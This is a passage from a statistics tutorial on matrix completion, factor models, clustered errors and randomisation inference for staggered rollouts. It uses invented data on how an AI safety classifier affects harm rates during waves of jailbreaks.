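| Product (invented data) | Response to jailbreaks | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, never treated | 1 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| D, never treated | 4 | 40 | 48 | 68 |
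| A, without the classifier | 2 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| A, as observed | 2 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

Between months 2 and 3, C rises by 8 and D by 20. If jailbreaks add $w$ to C and $4w$ to D, and the holiday adds $h$ to both, then $w + h = 8$ and $4w + h = 20$, so $w$ and $h$ are both 4. A's untreated rate therefore rises by 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, to 36, and the estimated effect is −6. Difference-in-differences with C and D weighted equally as the comparison group would subtract their average rise of 14 and give −8.

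### Factors and loadings

The wave of jailbreaks is a factor, meaning a shock that all products share over time. A product's loading is the strength with which it responds, here 1, 4 or 2. A factor model for the untreated harm rate is

$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \beta_t + L_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad L_{it} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir} v_{tr}.$$

The product effect $\alpha_i$ and month effect $\beta_t$ are the same as in two-way fixed effects. $L_{it}$ sums the contributions of $R$ factors, where $v_{tr}$ is the size of factor $r$ in month $t$ and $u_{ir}$ is the loading of product $i$ on that factor. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise specific to product $i$ in month $t$. The online tutorial *Matrix Completion Methods* swaps the terms, using "factor" for the product's number, $u_{ir}$, and "loading" for the month's, $v_{tr}$.

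If every product has the same loading on a factor, as with the holiday, the factor adds the same amount to every product in a given month and becomes part of the month effect. Parallel trends also holds if loadings differ between products but the treated and comparison groups have the same average loading. It fails when their average loadings differ and the factor changes over time.

A table has low rank if a few factors can reproduce it, and low rank makes the blanks predictable. With one factor, a product's whole row depends on one loading, which the analyst can estimate from the months before launch.

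### Singular values and the nuclear norm

To find out how many factors there are, statisticians use the singular value decomposition, which splits the table into layers. Each layer is one pattern across products multiplied by one pattern across months. The layer's singular value measures its size, and the number of nonzero singular values is the table's rank.

For the opening example without the holiday, the untreated rates of C and A are

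$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 12 & 16 \\ 20 & 24 & 32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is twice the first, so one layer is enough to reproduce the matrix, and the singular values are 50 and 0. Difference-in-differences would put 28 in place of 32, which changes the singular values to about 47.5 and 1.3. The second value is no longer zero because A is no longer exactly proportional to C.

Real tables contain noise, so they have many small singular values. Athey and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, because searching directly for the lowest-rank table that fits the observed rates reasonably well isn't computationally feasible for large tables with complicated gaps. The penalty tends to push small singular values to exactly zero, so it usually produces a table of low rank, and fast algorithms can compute the answer. Penalising the sum of the squared singular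 values would also be easy to compute, but it would fill every blank with zero.

The nuclear norm is a substitute for rank, but minimising it does not always minimise rank. In the two-product table, filling the blank with the true value of 32 gives rank one and a nuclear norm of 50. Filling it with 15.6 gives rank two and a nuclear norm of 47.2, the smallest possible with the five observed rates unchanged. An analyst who minimised the nuclear norm alone would therefore estimate an effect of 26 − 15.6 = +10.4 and conclude that the classifier was harmful.

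### Leaving the product and month effects alone

This error arises because the penalty pulls the whole table towards zero, while harm rates lie well above it. Athey and colleagues therefore estimate the product and month effects separately and penalise only what remains. Their estimator chooses $L$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{(i,t)\in O}\left(Y_{it} - L_{it} - \alpha_i - \beta_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert L \rVert_*.$$

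$O$ is the set of untreated product-months, and $|O|$ is their number. The sum measures how badly the model fits them. $\lVert L \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm of $L$, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how much fit the analyst gives up for a simpler table. $L$ could include the product and month effects, since they add at most two to its rank. Athey and colleagues keep them out of $L$, and so out of the penalty, because this greatly improves the predictions, much as statisticians don't penalise the intercept in a penalised regression. Most policy data also have enough untreated cells to estimate these effects accurately.

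Ben-Michael and Feller show how much subtracting state and year effects first can change an estimate. They studied American laws that let people carry concealed guns in public, using violent crime rates in 44 states from 1977 to 2014. Without this step, matrix completion estimated that the laws added 205 violent crimes per 100,000 people. That is implausibly large, since the gap between a state's best and worst years in the whole period averaged 342. With this step, matrix completion estimated a decrease of 8.5. Synthetic control, which compares each treated unit with a weighted average of untreated ones, estimated increases of 11 without the step and 23 with it.

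The faulty version also fitted the years before the laws almost perfectly, so an analyst who relied on an event-study plot would have seen nothing wrong. Ben-Michael and Feller warn that matrix completion can fit this closely because it over-fits, and they suggest a stricter check. The analyst pretends that each launch happened a few months early, leaves the months before the real launch out when fitting the model, and tests whether it estimates an effect in them.

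In the two-product example, leaving the effects unpenalised removes the pull towards zero but still doesn't recover the true effect. Whatever the penalty, the estimator fills the blank with 27 and gives an effect of −1, the same as the imputation estimator. C is the only untreated product in month 3, so the month effect absorbs its whole rise and leaves nothing from which to estimate the wave. In the three-product table with the holiday, which adds product D, the estimator fills the blank with the correct 36 when the penalty is very small. A very large penalty removes the factor altogether, and the estimator fills in 38.5, again the same as the imputation estimator.

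### Shrink, refill and repeat

Athey and colleagues compute the estimate with an algorithm called soft-impute, which other statisticians developed for general tables with gaps. It alternates between guessing the blanks and simplifying the table. Leaving out the product and month effects for the moment, each pass computes

$$L^{(k+1)} = \text{shrink}_{\lambda|O|/2}\left\{P_O(Y) + P_O^{\perp}(L^{(k)})\right\}.$$

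$P_O(Y)$ keeps the observed untreated rates and puts zeros elsewhere, while $P_O^{\perp}(L^{(k)})$ keeps the current guesses for the blanks only. Together they make a full table. The steps are:

1. Put zero in every blank.
2. Compute the singular values of the full table.
3. Subtract $\lambda|O|/2$ from each one, and replace any negative result with zero.
4. Rebuild the table from the reduced singular values, keeping the patterns across products and months unchanged.
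5. Copy the rebuilt values into the blanks, and restore the observed rates everywhere else.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the rebuilt table no longer changes.

With a zero in the blank, the opening two-product table has singular values of about 35.8 and 14.0. If the analyst subtracts 1 from each and rebuilds the table, the blank becomes 0.3. The analyst then restores the observed rates, leaves 0.3 in the blank, and repeats the calculation. Because the observed rates are restored at every pass, the guess keeps moving towards a value that fits the pattern.

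If the model includes product and month effects, the algorithm updates them by ordinary least squares after each pass and shrinks only the variation they don't explain. When the algorithm finishes, the analyst adds $\alpha_i$, $\beta_t$ and $L_{it}$ to get each missing untreated rate, then follows the remaining steps of the imputation estimator.

The difference between the observed and predicted rates for one product in one month is still a poor estimate of the safety measure's effect on that product in that month. As Ben-Michael and Feller point out, the difference includes that month's noise, which no completion method can predict. Averaging the differences over many treated product-months reduces the noise.

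### Choosing the penalty

Athey and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means hiding some known values and checking how well the model predicts them. Suppose a company tracks 20 products for 24 months, and 360 of the 480 cells are untreated. The analyst keeps a random 270 of the 360 (75%) to match the share of the full table that is untreated, and hides the other 90. The analyst then fits the model with penalties ranging from very large down to zero and records the squared errors on the hidden cells. After repeating this with, say, five random subsets, the analyst picks the penalty with the lowest average error.

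This procedure hides cells at random, but a safety rollout creates blanks that run from each launch to the end of the table. A randomly hidden rate for May usually has visible rates for April and June, while a real blank may fall eight months after the product's last untreated rate. Ben-Michael and Feller therefore caution that errors on the hidden cells may not represent errors on the real blanks. Hiding each treated product's last few months before launch would be closer to the real task. Researchers do this when all treated units start together, but the approach may not extend to other patterns.

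A well-chosen penalty still shrinks real factors along with noise, so it can bias the predictions even when the low-rank model is right. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) makes this point about any fixed positive penalty.

### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control as relatives

Athey and colleagues prove that several methods minimise the same sum of squared errors and differ only in how they restrict the factors. Their proof covers a table with a single blank. Three of the methods are:

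| Method | Factors | Product and month effects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | None | Both free |
| Synthetic control | The other products' own rates, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one | None |
| Matrix completion | Any number, with a penalty on their size | Both free |

Without any restriction on the factors, an analyst could add them until the model fitted every observed rate perfectly, and the missing rate could still take many values. Difference-in-differences avoids this by allowing no factors.

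Synthetic control treats each comparison product's history as a factor and uses the weighted average that best matches the treated product before launch. In the three-product table, weights of 2/3 on C and 1/3 on D exactly reproduce A's rates of 20 and 24. The same weights give (2 × 20 + 68)/3 = 36 in month 3, so synthetic control also gives the true effect.

The theorem also covers two related regressions. A "vertical" regression predicts a treated product's harm rate from other products' rates in the same month, like synthetic control but with unrestricted weights, and needs more months than products. A "horizontal" regression predicts a product's latest rate from its own earlier ones, using a relationship learned from untreated products, and needs more products than months. Matrix completion can use patterns in both directions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one in advance. The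 later section on simulated data and published studies compares the accuracy of these methods.

### What replaces parallel trends

The error bound of Athey and colleagues assumes that, given the low-rank part of the table, launch dates are independent of the remaining noise and of one another. Alexopoulos (2026), in *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data*, makes a similar assumption about the noise, that launches may depend on the loadings but not on the errors particular to a product and month.

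A company may therefore cover its most dangerous products first, or those most affected by jailbreaks. In the opening example, it could have chosen A because A's loading was 2. *Generalized Synthetic Control Method* (Xu, 2017) gives the example of a state that passes a law because its voters have become more liberal. A factor can capture that change if it is part of a national shift to which some states respond more than others.

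Matrix completion doesn't allow for launches caused by noise in the harm rate. In the earlier example, a useless classifier was launched because of a one-month jailbreak spike. That spike counts as noise in the model because no other product shared it. *fect* (2026), the manual for a widely used software package that Xu maintains, warns that estimators of this family generally can't handle "feedback", where past outcomes influence who gets the treatment. If the jailbreak had hit many products at once, with different strengths, a factor could account for it.

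The requirement that launch dates be independent of one another is also awkward for companies, which normally draw up one schedule for all their products. If a team can manage only one launch a month, each date depends on the others.

The low-rank model must also hold after launch. Xu assumes that the same factors affect treated and comparison units, and that the number of factors doesn't change during the study. Suppose a new kind of attack appears two months after A gets its classifier. The untreated products show how large the wave is, but A's history doesn't show how strongly A would have responded to it without the classifier. The model can only use A's response to earlier waves, which might have relied on different weaknesses. As with parallel trends, no data can directly test the assumption that the model holds after launch. The method also still requires no anticipation and no spillover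 between products.

### The error bound for staggered launches

Athey and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a version of their estimator without product and month effects. Let $N$ be the number of products, $T$ the number of months, $L^*$ the true low-rank table and $\hat L$ the estimate. For a suitable penalty, and with probability above $1 - 2(N+T)^{-2}$, the typical error per cell satisfies

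$$\frac{\lVert \hat L - L^* \rVert_F}{\sqrt{NT}} \le C\sqrt{\max\left\{\frac{L_{\max}^2 \log(N+T)}{N p_c},\; S + \frac{L_{\max}^2}{\sqrt{N p_c}}\right\}},$$

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2 R}{p_c^2}\max\left\{\frac{\log(N+T)}{T},\; \frac{\log^3(N+T)}{N}\right\}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error over the whole table. On the right, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $R$ is the rank, $L_{\max}$ is a cap on the size of the true entries and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The error shrinks as the company adds products and months, and grows when there is more noise, more factors or fewer never-treated products.

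The theorem accounts for that scarcity through $p_c$, the smallest probability that any product has of staying untreated to the end of the study. The company can therefore expect at least $N p_c$ never-treated products. If the company is certain to cover its flagship app, $p_c$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many other products stay untreated. This is because the table could have a rate of zero for every product except the flagship. Such a table has rank one, but once the flagship gets the measure, the other rows don't indicate what its untreated rate would have been. Athey and colleagues say that excluding such extreme tables would let the bound depend on the average probability instead.

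The bound describes how errors behave in large tables and is little help with small ones. Even when 16 never-treated products are expected, the term $L_{\max}^2/\sqrt{N p_c}$ alone makes the right side half of $L_{\max}$, before multiplying by $C$. The bound also averages over all cells, including the observed ones. If a tenth of the cells are blank and all the error falls on them, the typical error in the blanks is about three times the average for the table. The bound isn't a confidence interval, and a later section covers intervals for matrix completion.

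### Why staggered gaps are harder to fill

Much of the theory of matrix completion concerns tables such as film ratings, where each person has rated a few films, and it usually treats the gaps as random. Random gaps leave observed cells in every part of the table, so a model that fits those cells well tends to fit the blanks well too. Choi and Yuan (2023), in *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random*, explain that this reasoning fails when the gaps follow a pattern. In a safety rollout, most untreated cells come from the early months and most blanks from the late ones, so a model can fit the early months closely and still be wrong about the later ones.

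Each launch also removes a product's untreated rates for all later months, so a table with many observed cells may still have few products with untreated rates in the final months. For a table of $N$ products and $N$ months, Athey and colleagues find that staggered gaps require about $\sqrt{N}$ times as many observed cells per column as random gaps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 products and 100 months, that is ten times as many.

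Yan and Wainwright (2024) note in *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data* that nuclear-norm completion is known to be optimal for randomly missing entries, but that nobody had shown the same for staggered adoption.

### Other estimators that use factors

Xu's generalised synthetic control also uses a factor model. It estimates the factors from never-treated units alone, then finds each treated unit's loadings from its months before launch. The opening calculation did this on a small scale, taking the factor from C and the loading of 2 from A's first two months. Matrix completion learns from products that will get the measure later as well as never-treated ones, so it has more data in a staggered rollout. According to *fect*, generalised synthetic control suits a company with only a few treated products, provided the measure stays on once launched.

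Xu names two weaknesses of generalised synthetic control. It needs more pre-launch data than fixed effects do, and its estimates can be biased when there are few pre-launch periods. It also extrapolates without warning. In the opening example, ordinary synthetic control would have only C to work with, and C's rates of 10 and 12 are far below A's 20 and 24, so the analyst would see that no good match exists. Generalised synthetic control would double C's rates. Doubling is correct in this example, but if A's response had been different at higher levels, the output would not show the error. Xu recommends plotting the raw data next to the predictions.

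Synthetic difference-in-differences, from *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018), weights both the comparison units and the earlier periods, then takes the usual difference in differences, so the weighted comparison group can have a different level of harm from the treated group. *Synthetic Interventions* (2020) describes the model behind synthetic difference-in-differences as a low-rank table plus noise, the same starting point as matrix completion.

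Several later estimators tackle staggered gaps directly:

- **Choi and Yuan** fill a few blanks at a time. For each small group they build a smaller table from the treated products in question and the products still untreated, so that only a few cells are missing. Their error limit applies to every cell instead of the average. It falls roughly with the square root of the number of comparison products or pre-launch months, whichever is smaller.
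- **Yan and Wainwright** reduce the staircase to a table with four blocks, one of them missing. They estimate loadings from the months when every product was untreated, clean the noise from the rates of products that stay untreated, and use a regression to predict the missing block. This takes much less computation than nuclear-norm completion.
- Bordino, Berrett and Klopp (2026), in *Estimation of Linear Functionals in Multilayer Panels under Staggered Adoption*, combine several tables that share factors. In their study of COVID-19 policies, the main table had only two fully observed rows, and borrowing from a related table made the estimates more accurate. A company might similarly combine its tables for fraud, self-harm and other categories of harm. The gain from adding tables eventually stops, because some of the uncertainty is specific to the table of interest.
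- Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Inference in Causal Latent Factor Models*, use matrix completion twice, to predict outcomes and to estimate each unit's probability of treatment. They then combine the two, so that errors in one part do less damage.

In *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data*, Deb, Dwivedi and Basu (2025) model how the factors change over time and use this to forecast beyond the observed data. This could in principle estimate untreated rates for months after the last product has received the measure, when no comparison product remains. It would work only if future waves of jailbreaks followed the same pattern over time as past ones, which seems doubtful when attackers keep inventing new methods.

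### When there is too little data

In a small table, fitting even one factor can take as many numbers as there are untreated rates, or more. Product and month effects take $N + T - 1$ numbers, and one factor takes another $N + T - 3$. The table of C, D and A over three months therefore needs 5 + 3 = 8 numbers and has exactly eight untreated rates. The estimator found the right answer because the data had no noise. If A's rate in month 2 had been 25 instead of 24, the nearly unpenalised estimator would have filled the blank with 39 instead of 36. An error of 1 in the data becomes an error of 3 in the estimate, compared with 0.5 for the imputation estimator. The three-product table from the start, with four months and two launches, also has eight untreated rates but would need ten numbers.

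The counts for each product and month matter as well as the total. With product and month effects in the model, the number of pre-launch months for each treated product must exceed the number of factors, and so must the number of untreated products in each later month. These are minimums for data without noise, and a real company needs several times as many. In the earlier example of uneven adaptation, A's untreated rate rose by 3 a month and C's by 1. One factor describes this perfectly, but A had only one month before its launch, so no method could learn A's loading from that history.

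Software will return an estimate even when the data can't identify a factor. With only C for comparison, matrix completion gave the same answer as the imputation estimator, and the analyst couldn't have told from the result that the more flexible model had added nothing. Ben-Michael and Feller consider even the typical American policy study, with about 50 states and 50 years, small for theory that relies on tables growing without limit. Xu (2017) likewise proves his results for the case where the numbers of pre-launch periods and control units keep growing. Other research, including *Identification and estimation of treatment effects in a linear factor model* (2025), treats the number of periods as fixed and may suit short histories better.

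A company with five products and a year of monthly rates is far below these sizes. It could switch to weekly rates to get four times as many columns, but each would rest on a quarter of the conversations, which doubles the sampling error. If the year contained only one wave of jailbreaks, the weekly table would still show how each product responded to only that wave. Similarly, splitting each product by country adds rows, but they add little information if the countries share the same filters, model and attackers.

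## When difference-in-differences intervals are valid

Suppose a company uses difference-in-differences to estimate that a classifier lowered the harm rate by 5 per 10,000 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true effect. The meaning of that 95% depends on what would change from one repetition to the next.

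The estimated effect of a rollout depends on which conversations the company sampled to label, which shocks hit each product (such as a jailbreak spreading in one app), and which launch dates the company picked. An interval that accounts only for the sampling of conversations can be very narrow and still miss the true effect most of the time.

In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) call an interval model-based if it allows for shocks to outcomes, and design-based if it allows for chance in who gets treated and when. A company that measures every conversation in every product still faces uncertainty. They explain such uncertainty with an idea from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 treated a complete set of data as one of the many ways events could have gone. The company needs a model-based interval to judge whether its classifier lowered harm or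 the drop was due to chance.

### Why millions of conversations don't help

At a harm rate of 20 per 10,000, a sample of a million conversations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002 \times 0.998}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.000045,$$

or 0.45 per 10,000. With one treated product and one comparison product, each measured before and after launch, the estimate combines four such rates and has a standard error of about 0.9. The interval around −5 then runs from −6.8 to −3.2.

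Now suppose each product's true rate also varies from month to month, independently of the other products, with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of each measured rate rises from 0.2 to 4.2. The standard error of the four-rate comparison becomes $\sqrt{4 \times 4.2}$, or about 4.1, and the interval runs from −13 to +3. Labelling ten times as many conversations would only reduce the standard error to 4.0.

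MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain the general problem with the Moulton factor. If $M$ observations in a group have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, ignoring it understates the variance by a factor of

$$1 + (M-1)\rho.$$

In the example, the monthly shock gives conversations in the same product and month a correlation of only 0.00002. With a million conversations, the factor is still about 21. Its square root, 4.6, is the ratio of the two standard errors, 4.1 and 0.9.

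### Shocks that last for months

More months of data can help, but they help less when shocks persist. With 12 months before launch and 12 after, and a new shock every month, the standard error for the two products falls to about 1.2, ignoring sampling error. If each shock lasts six months, each 12-month average contains only two independent shocks, and the standard error is 2.8. In that case, an analyst who assumed independent months would declare a measure with no effect to be effective or harmful about 42% of the time, instead of 5%.

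Statisticians call this persistence serial correlation. According to *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026), Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan drew economists' attention to the problem in 2004 and suggested clustered standard errors as a remedy. The analyst puts all of a product's months into one cluster. Errors within a cluster can then have any pattern of correlation, but errors in different clusters must be independent.

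If all the treated products launch on the same date, clustering amounts to reducing each product to one number, its average rate after launch minus its average rate before. With $N_1$ treated products and $N_0$ comparison products, the estimated variance of the effect is, apart from a small correction,

$$\hat V = \frac{\hat\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{\hat\sigma_0^2}{N_0}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of those changes among the treated products, and $\hat\sigma_0^2$ is their variance among the comparison products. The number of months doesn't appear in the formula, so extra months help only if they make each product's change less noisy.

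Products that share a model and filters, such as the country versions of one app, aren't independent and belong in one cluster.

### Few treated products

With one treated product, its change equals the treated average, so $\hat\sigma_1^2$ is zero. The formula then leaves out the treated product's noise, which is the larger source of error. With 100 comparison products and equal noise in every product, the estimated variance is about 100 times too small. In a simulation by Alvarez and colleagues, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 84% with one treated product and 15% with five.

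Whether an interval is valid depends on the number of treated products, not their share. Fifty treated products out of 5,000 may be enough, but three out of six are too few. The interval also fails if there is only one comparison product, because the comparison group's half of the formula then has the same problem.

Having many observations per product doesn't solve this, because the average of a few cluster-level shocks may still be far from normally distributed (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). Harm rates seem especially prone to non-normal shocks, because a viral jailbreak can raise a rate much more than a quiet month can lower it.

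Staggered launches worsen the problem by spreading the treated products over many dates. Large-sample theory often assumes, as Anteneh does, that every cohort grows in proportion to the total number of units while the number of periods stays fixed. If a company launches the measure in one product a month, each cohort contains only one product, however long the rollout lasts.

### Products of unequal size

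Clustered errors also become unreliable when one product dominates the estimate. Suppose a company has ten treated products and weights them by conversations, and its main app has 91% of the conversations while the other nine have 1% each. If their shocks are equally large, the average is as noisy as an equally weighted average of

$$\frac{1}{0.91^2 + 9 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.2$$

products. The company has ten clusters on paper but little more than one in practice.

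Weighting products equally avoids this but estimates a different quantity (see the opening section). It also gives more influence to small products, whose measured rates are noisier. For a product with 10,000 conversations a month instead of a million, a harm rate of 20 per 10,000 has a standard error of 4.5 per 10,000 from sampling alone.

### Resampling whole products

Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator comes with a multiplier bootstrap. The software calculates how much each product contributes to the error of the estimate. In each of perhaps 1,000 rounds, it multiplies each product's contribution by its own random number with mean 0 and variance 1, then adds the average of the multiplied contributions to the original estimate. The spread of the resulting estimates gives the standard error.

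Karim and colleagues note that this procedure never re-estimates the effect, so it is just a convenient way to compute the same variance as the standard formula. It therefore shares the formula's weakness when few products are treated. If a cohort has one product, that product's contribution is zero, and multiplying zero by a random number adds no uncertainty. They also object to the default of using the normal distribution, which multiplies the standard error by 1.96. With eight clusters, the usual t distribution would use a multiplier of 2.36.

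They propose the cluster jackknife instead. The analyst removes each of the $H$ products in turn, recalculates the effect, and records how far it moves from the full estimate. If removing product $h$ moves it by $d_h$, the estimated variance is

$$\hat V_{\text{jack}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)\left(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_H^2\right).$$

In simulations, the jackknife was much more reliable than the default methods, but it still gave too many false positives when few clusters were treated.

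The jackknife doesn't work on the invented three-product table, because removing C leaves no never-treated comparison. Suppose there were a second never-treated product, identical to C. Removing A then changes the estimate from −4.25 to −2, removing B changes it to −5, and removing either comparison product changes nothing. The data contain no noise, so the jackknife standard error of about 2.1 comes entirely from the difference between the effects in A and B. That difference matters to a company predicting the effect in other products, but not to one that only wants to know what happened in A and B.

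The leave-one-out estimates are useful in themselves because they show a company whether one product has a large influence on its result. When Karim and colleagues re-analysed data on American minimum wages and teenage employment, the default standard error was 0.017 and the jackknife standard error was 0.196. Removing one comparison state, Indiana, changed the estimate from −0.049 to +0.148.

The wild cluster bootstrap re-estimates the effect in every round:

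1. Fit the regression with the effect fixed at zero.
2. For each product, choose +1 or −1 at random and multiply all its residuals by that number.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values, estimate the effect on the new data, and divide it by its standard error.
4. Repeat many times, and find how often this ratio is at least as large as in the real data.

Flipping a product's whole history together preserves the correlation between its months. To form an interval, the analyst repeats the procedure with the effect fixed at other values and keeps the values the test doesn't reject. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including this method in most analyses of clustered regressions.

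This method still needs several treated products. Alvarez and colleagues show that with many comparison products, it becomes equivalent in some settings to flipping the signs of the treated products' estimated effects. With $N_1$ treated products there are $2^{N_1}$ sign patterns, and each pattern and its opposite give estimates of the same size, so the sign-flipping p-value can't fall below $2/2^{N_1}$. This minimum is 0.5 with two treated products, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with six.

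Sign-flipping allows some treated products to be noisier than others, but it assumes that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. One-sided jailbreak spikes would violate this assumption. A classifier known to work better in one product than another would also violate it, because the difference in effects isn't random noise around zero.

### Bands for a whole event study

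An event study has a confidence interval for each month, and the more months it covers, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true effect. With 12 independent 95% intervals, that chance is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. An analyst who searches the plot for the month when a measure "started working" needs a simultaneous 95% band, which contains the true effects for every month in 95% of repeated samples.

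Callaway and Sant'Anna use a multiplier bootstrap to build a simultaneous 95% confidence band, which is meant to cover the true effects in all months at once. In each round, the software divides each month's simulated error by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these values replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for every month. The multiplier would be about 2.9 for 12 independent estimates, and it is smaller when errors in different months are correlated.

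The band relies on the bootstrap, so it can also be far too narrow when few products are treated. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, use never-treated products to measure the noise and build bands that remain valid even with one treated product.

### Measuring noise in the comparison products

We can't estimate how noisy a treated product's harm rate is from that product alone, so Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber's method uses products that never received the measure. With 40 such products, it computes each one's change in harm rate, subtracts the average of the 40 changes, and treats the results as errors that the treated product could have had.

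Suppose the estimated effect is −7, and the middle 95% of the comparison products' deviations run from −4 to +6. The true effect is −13 if a chance shock raised the treated product's harm rate by 6, and −3 if a chance shock lowered it by 4, so the interval runs from −13 to −3.

The method needs no model of serial correlation, because each product's change already includes it. But shocks must be independent across products and have the same distribution in the treated and comparison products. The measure's effect can be fixed at a different size in each product, but the measure mustn't change how much the rate fluctuates. A classifier that stops whole waves of jailbreaks might well make a product's harm rate steadier, and the interval could then be too wide.

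The original method also needs many comparison products. Alvarez and colleagues recommend a modified version that works with fewer. With one treated product and $N_0$ comparison products, its p-value can't fall below $1/(N_0+1)$, so a 5% test needs about 20 comparison products.

Product size matters here too. Suppose the treated product has 10,000 conversations a month and the comparison products have a million each. With monthly shocks of 2 and one month on each side of launch, the treated product's change has a standard deviation of 6.9, against 2.9 for each comparison product. Conley and Taber's interval would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, when it should extend about 14. Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto correct this by modelling the variance of a product's change as

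$$A + \frac{B}{\text{number of conversations}}.$$

$A$ represents shocks that don't shrink as a product gets larger, and $B$ represents sampling error. The analyst estimates both from the comparison products, then rescales those products' errors to match the treated product's size, here by a factor of 2.4. This requires many comparison products of varied sizes, and it corrects only for differences in noise that size or another recorded characteristic can predict.

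Alvarez and Ferman extend both methods to staggered launches. For each treated product, the analyst applies its launch date and baseline months to every never-treated product and records the false effects. The analyst treats these as the likely errors in that treated product's estimate, then combines the errors for all treated products to find the uncertainty in the average. The calculation uses each comparison product's whole history, so it preserves the correlation between effects in different months.

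A company with only a few comparison products has to assume more. Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang's method works with few treated and few comparison products if shocks are normally distributed and equally variable across products. With one treated product and nine comparison products whose changes have a standard deviation of 2.9, the t interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. With only two comparison products and the same standard deviation, it extends about 45 points.

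Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, relax the assumption of equal noise. Their test needs one treated cluster, at least two comparison clusters, and a limit on how much noisier the treated cluster could be. A company might assume that its app's changes have at most twice the variance of those in its other products. It could then raise the limit until the result stopped being significant, and readers could judge whether that much extra noise is plausible.

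### Reassigning the launch dates

If the company set its launch dates at random, the analyst can use randomisation inference. This method tests the hypothesis that the measure had no effect on any product in any month. Under that hypothesis, the harm rates would have been the same whatever the launch dates. The analyst can therefore reassign the dates in every possible way, recompute the estimate each time, and see how unusual the actual estimate is.

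The invented table has three products and three launch patterns, so the patterns can be assigned to the products in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The first row below shows the actual assignment.

| Classifier from month 2 | Classifier from month 4 | Never | Estimated effect (invented data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | −4.25 |
| A | C | B | −2.75 |
| B | A | C | −1.25 |
| B | C | A | +4 |
| C | A | B | +0.25 |
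| C | B | A | +4 |

The real assignment gives the largest estimate in either direction, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. It couldn't be lower, even though the classifier worked and the data contain no noise. With eight products in four waves of two, there are

$$\frac{8!}{2!\,2!\,2!\,2!} = 2{,}520$$

assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0004. Eight products are too few for ordinary clustered errors but enough for this test.

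To form an interval, the analyst assumes the measure has the same effect in every treated product-month, subtracts a proposed effect from the treated rates, and repeats the test. The interval contains every proposed effect that the test doesn't reject. With six assignments, a 5% test can't reject any value, so the 95% interval includes every possible effect.

The p-value is exact for the hypothesis that the measure had no effect on any product, but not for the hypothesis that its average effect was zero. If a measure lowered harm in half of the products and raised it by the same amount in the rest, the average effect would be zero, but the test could reject more than 5% of the time. Alvarez and colleagues note that dividing each estimate by its standard error before ranking them makes the test approximately valid for the average too, if there are enough products.

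Random assignment can also put the smallest and noisiest products in the first wave. The test still has the right error rate over all possible schedules, but it may not over schedules with that kind of imbalance. The analyst can restrict the comparison to schedules with a similar imbalance, but this leaves fewer schedules to compare.

If the company chose the dates, the reassignments aren't equally likely and the p-value is no longer justified. *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (Picchetti, 2026) allows for unequal and unknown chances of assignment in a design with two periods. Its variance estimate tends to be too large, which makes the interval too wide. But the effect estimate at the centre of the interval still includes any difference between the trends that units more likely to get the policy and units less likely to get it would have had without it. The estimate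 would therefore be biased if the company covered its fastest-worsening products first.

### One cohort or one product

A company may want to know whether the measure worked in its main app, which the average effect across all products doesn't show. Estimating the effect for one product requires a stricter form of parallel trends, because opposite errors in two products can cancel in an average but not in either product's own estimate.

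*Which Policy Works, and Where?* (Austin, Karim and colleagues, September 2026), a study of state-level policy effects, examined inference for such estimates. The jackknife can't provide an interval for the effect on one product, or on a cohort with only one product, because removing that product removes the effect. Even when it can be computed, it gives too many false positives if the treated or comparison group is very small.

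For single states, they therefore use randomisation inference, keeping the state of interest treated in every reassignment, which leaves few possible assignments. With eight states and one launch at each of two dates, there are 56 assignments for the overall effect but only 14 for one state's effect, or 7 for the early state's effect before the second launch. When there are fewer than 99 alternative assignments, they smooth the distribution of the estimates from those assignments, so that the p-value depends on the estimates' sizes as well as their ranks.

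The false positive rate was close to 5% in most of their simulations, and somewhat lower for single states when only one state adopted at each date. But they don't settle how well the single-state test detects real effects, and the invented table gives reason to doubt that it detects them well. To test A's effect in month 2, the analyst keeps A's launch date and swaps those of B and C. The estimate is (19 − 20) − (11 − 10) = −2 with C as the comparison, and (19 − 20) − (31 − 30) = −2 with B. The estimates are equal, so the unsmoothed p-value is 1. If A's rate had fallen to 5 instead of 19, both estimates would be −16 and the p-value would still be 1.

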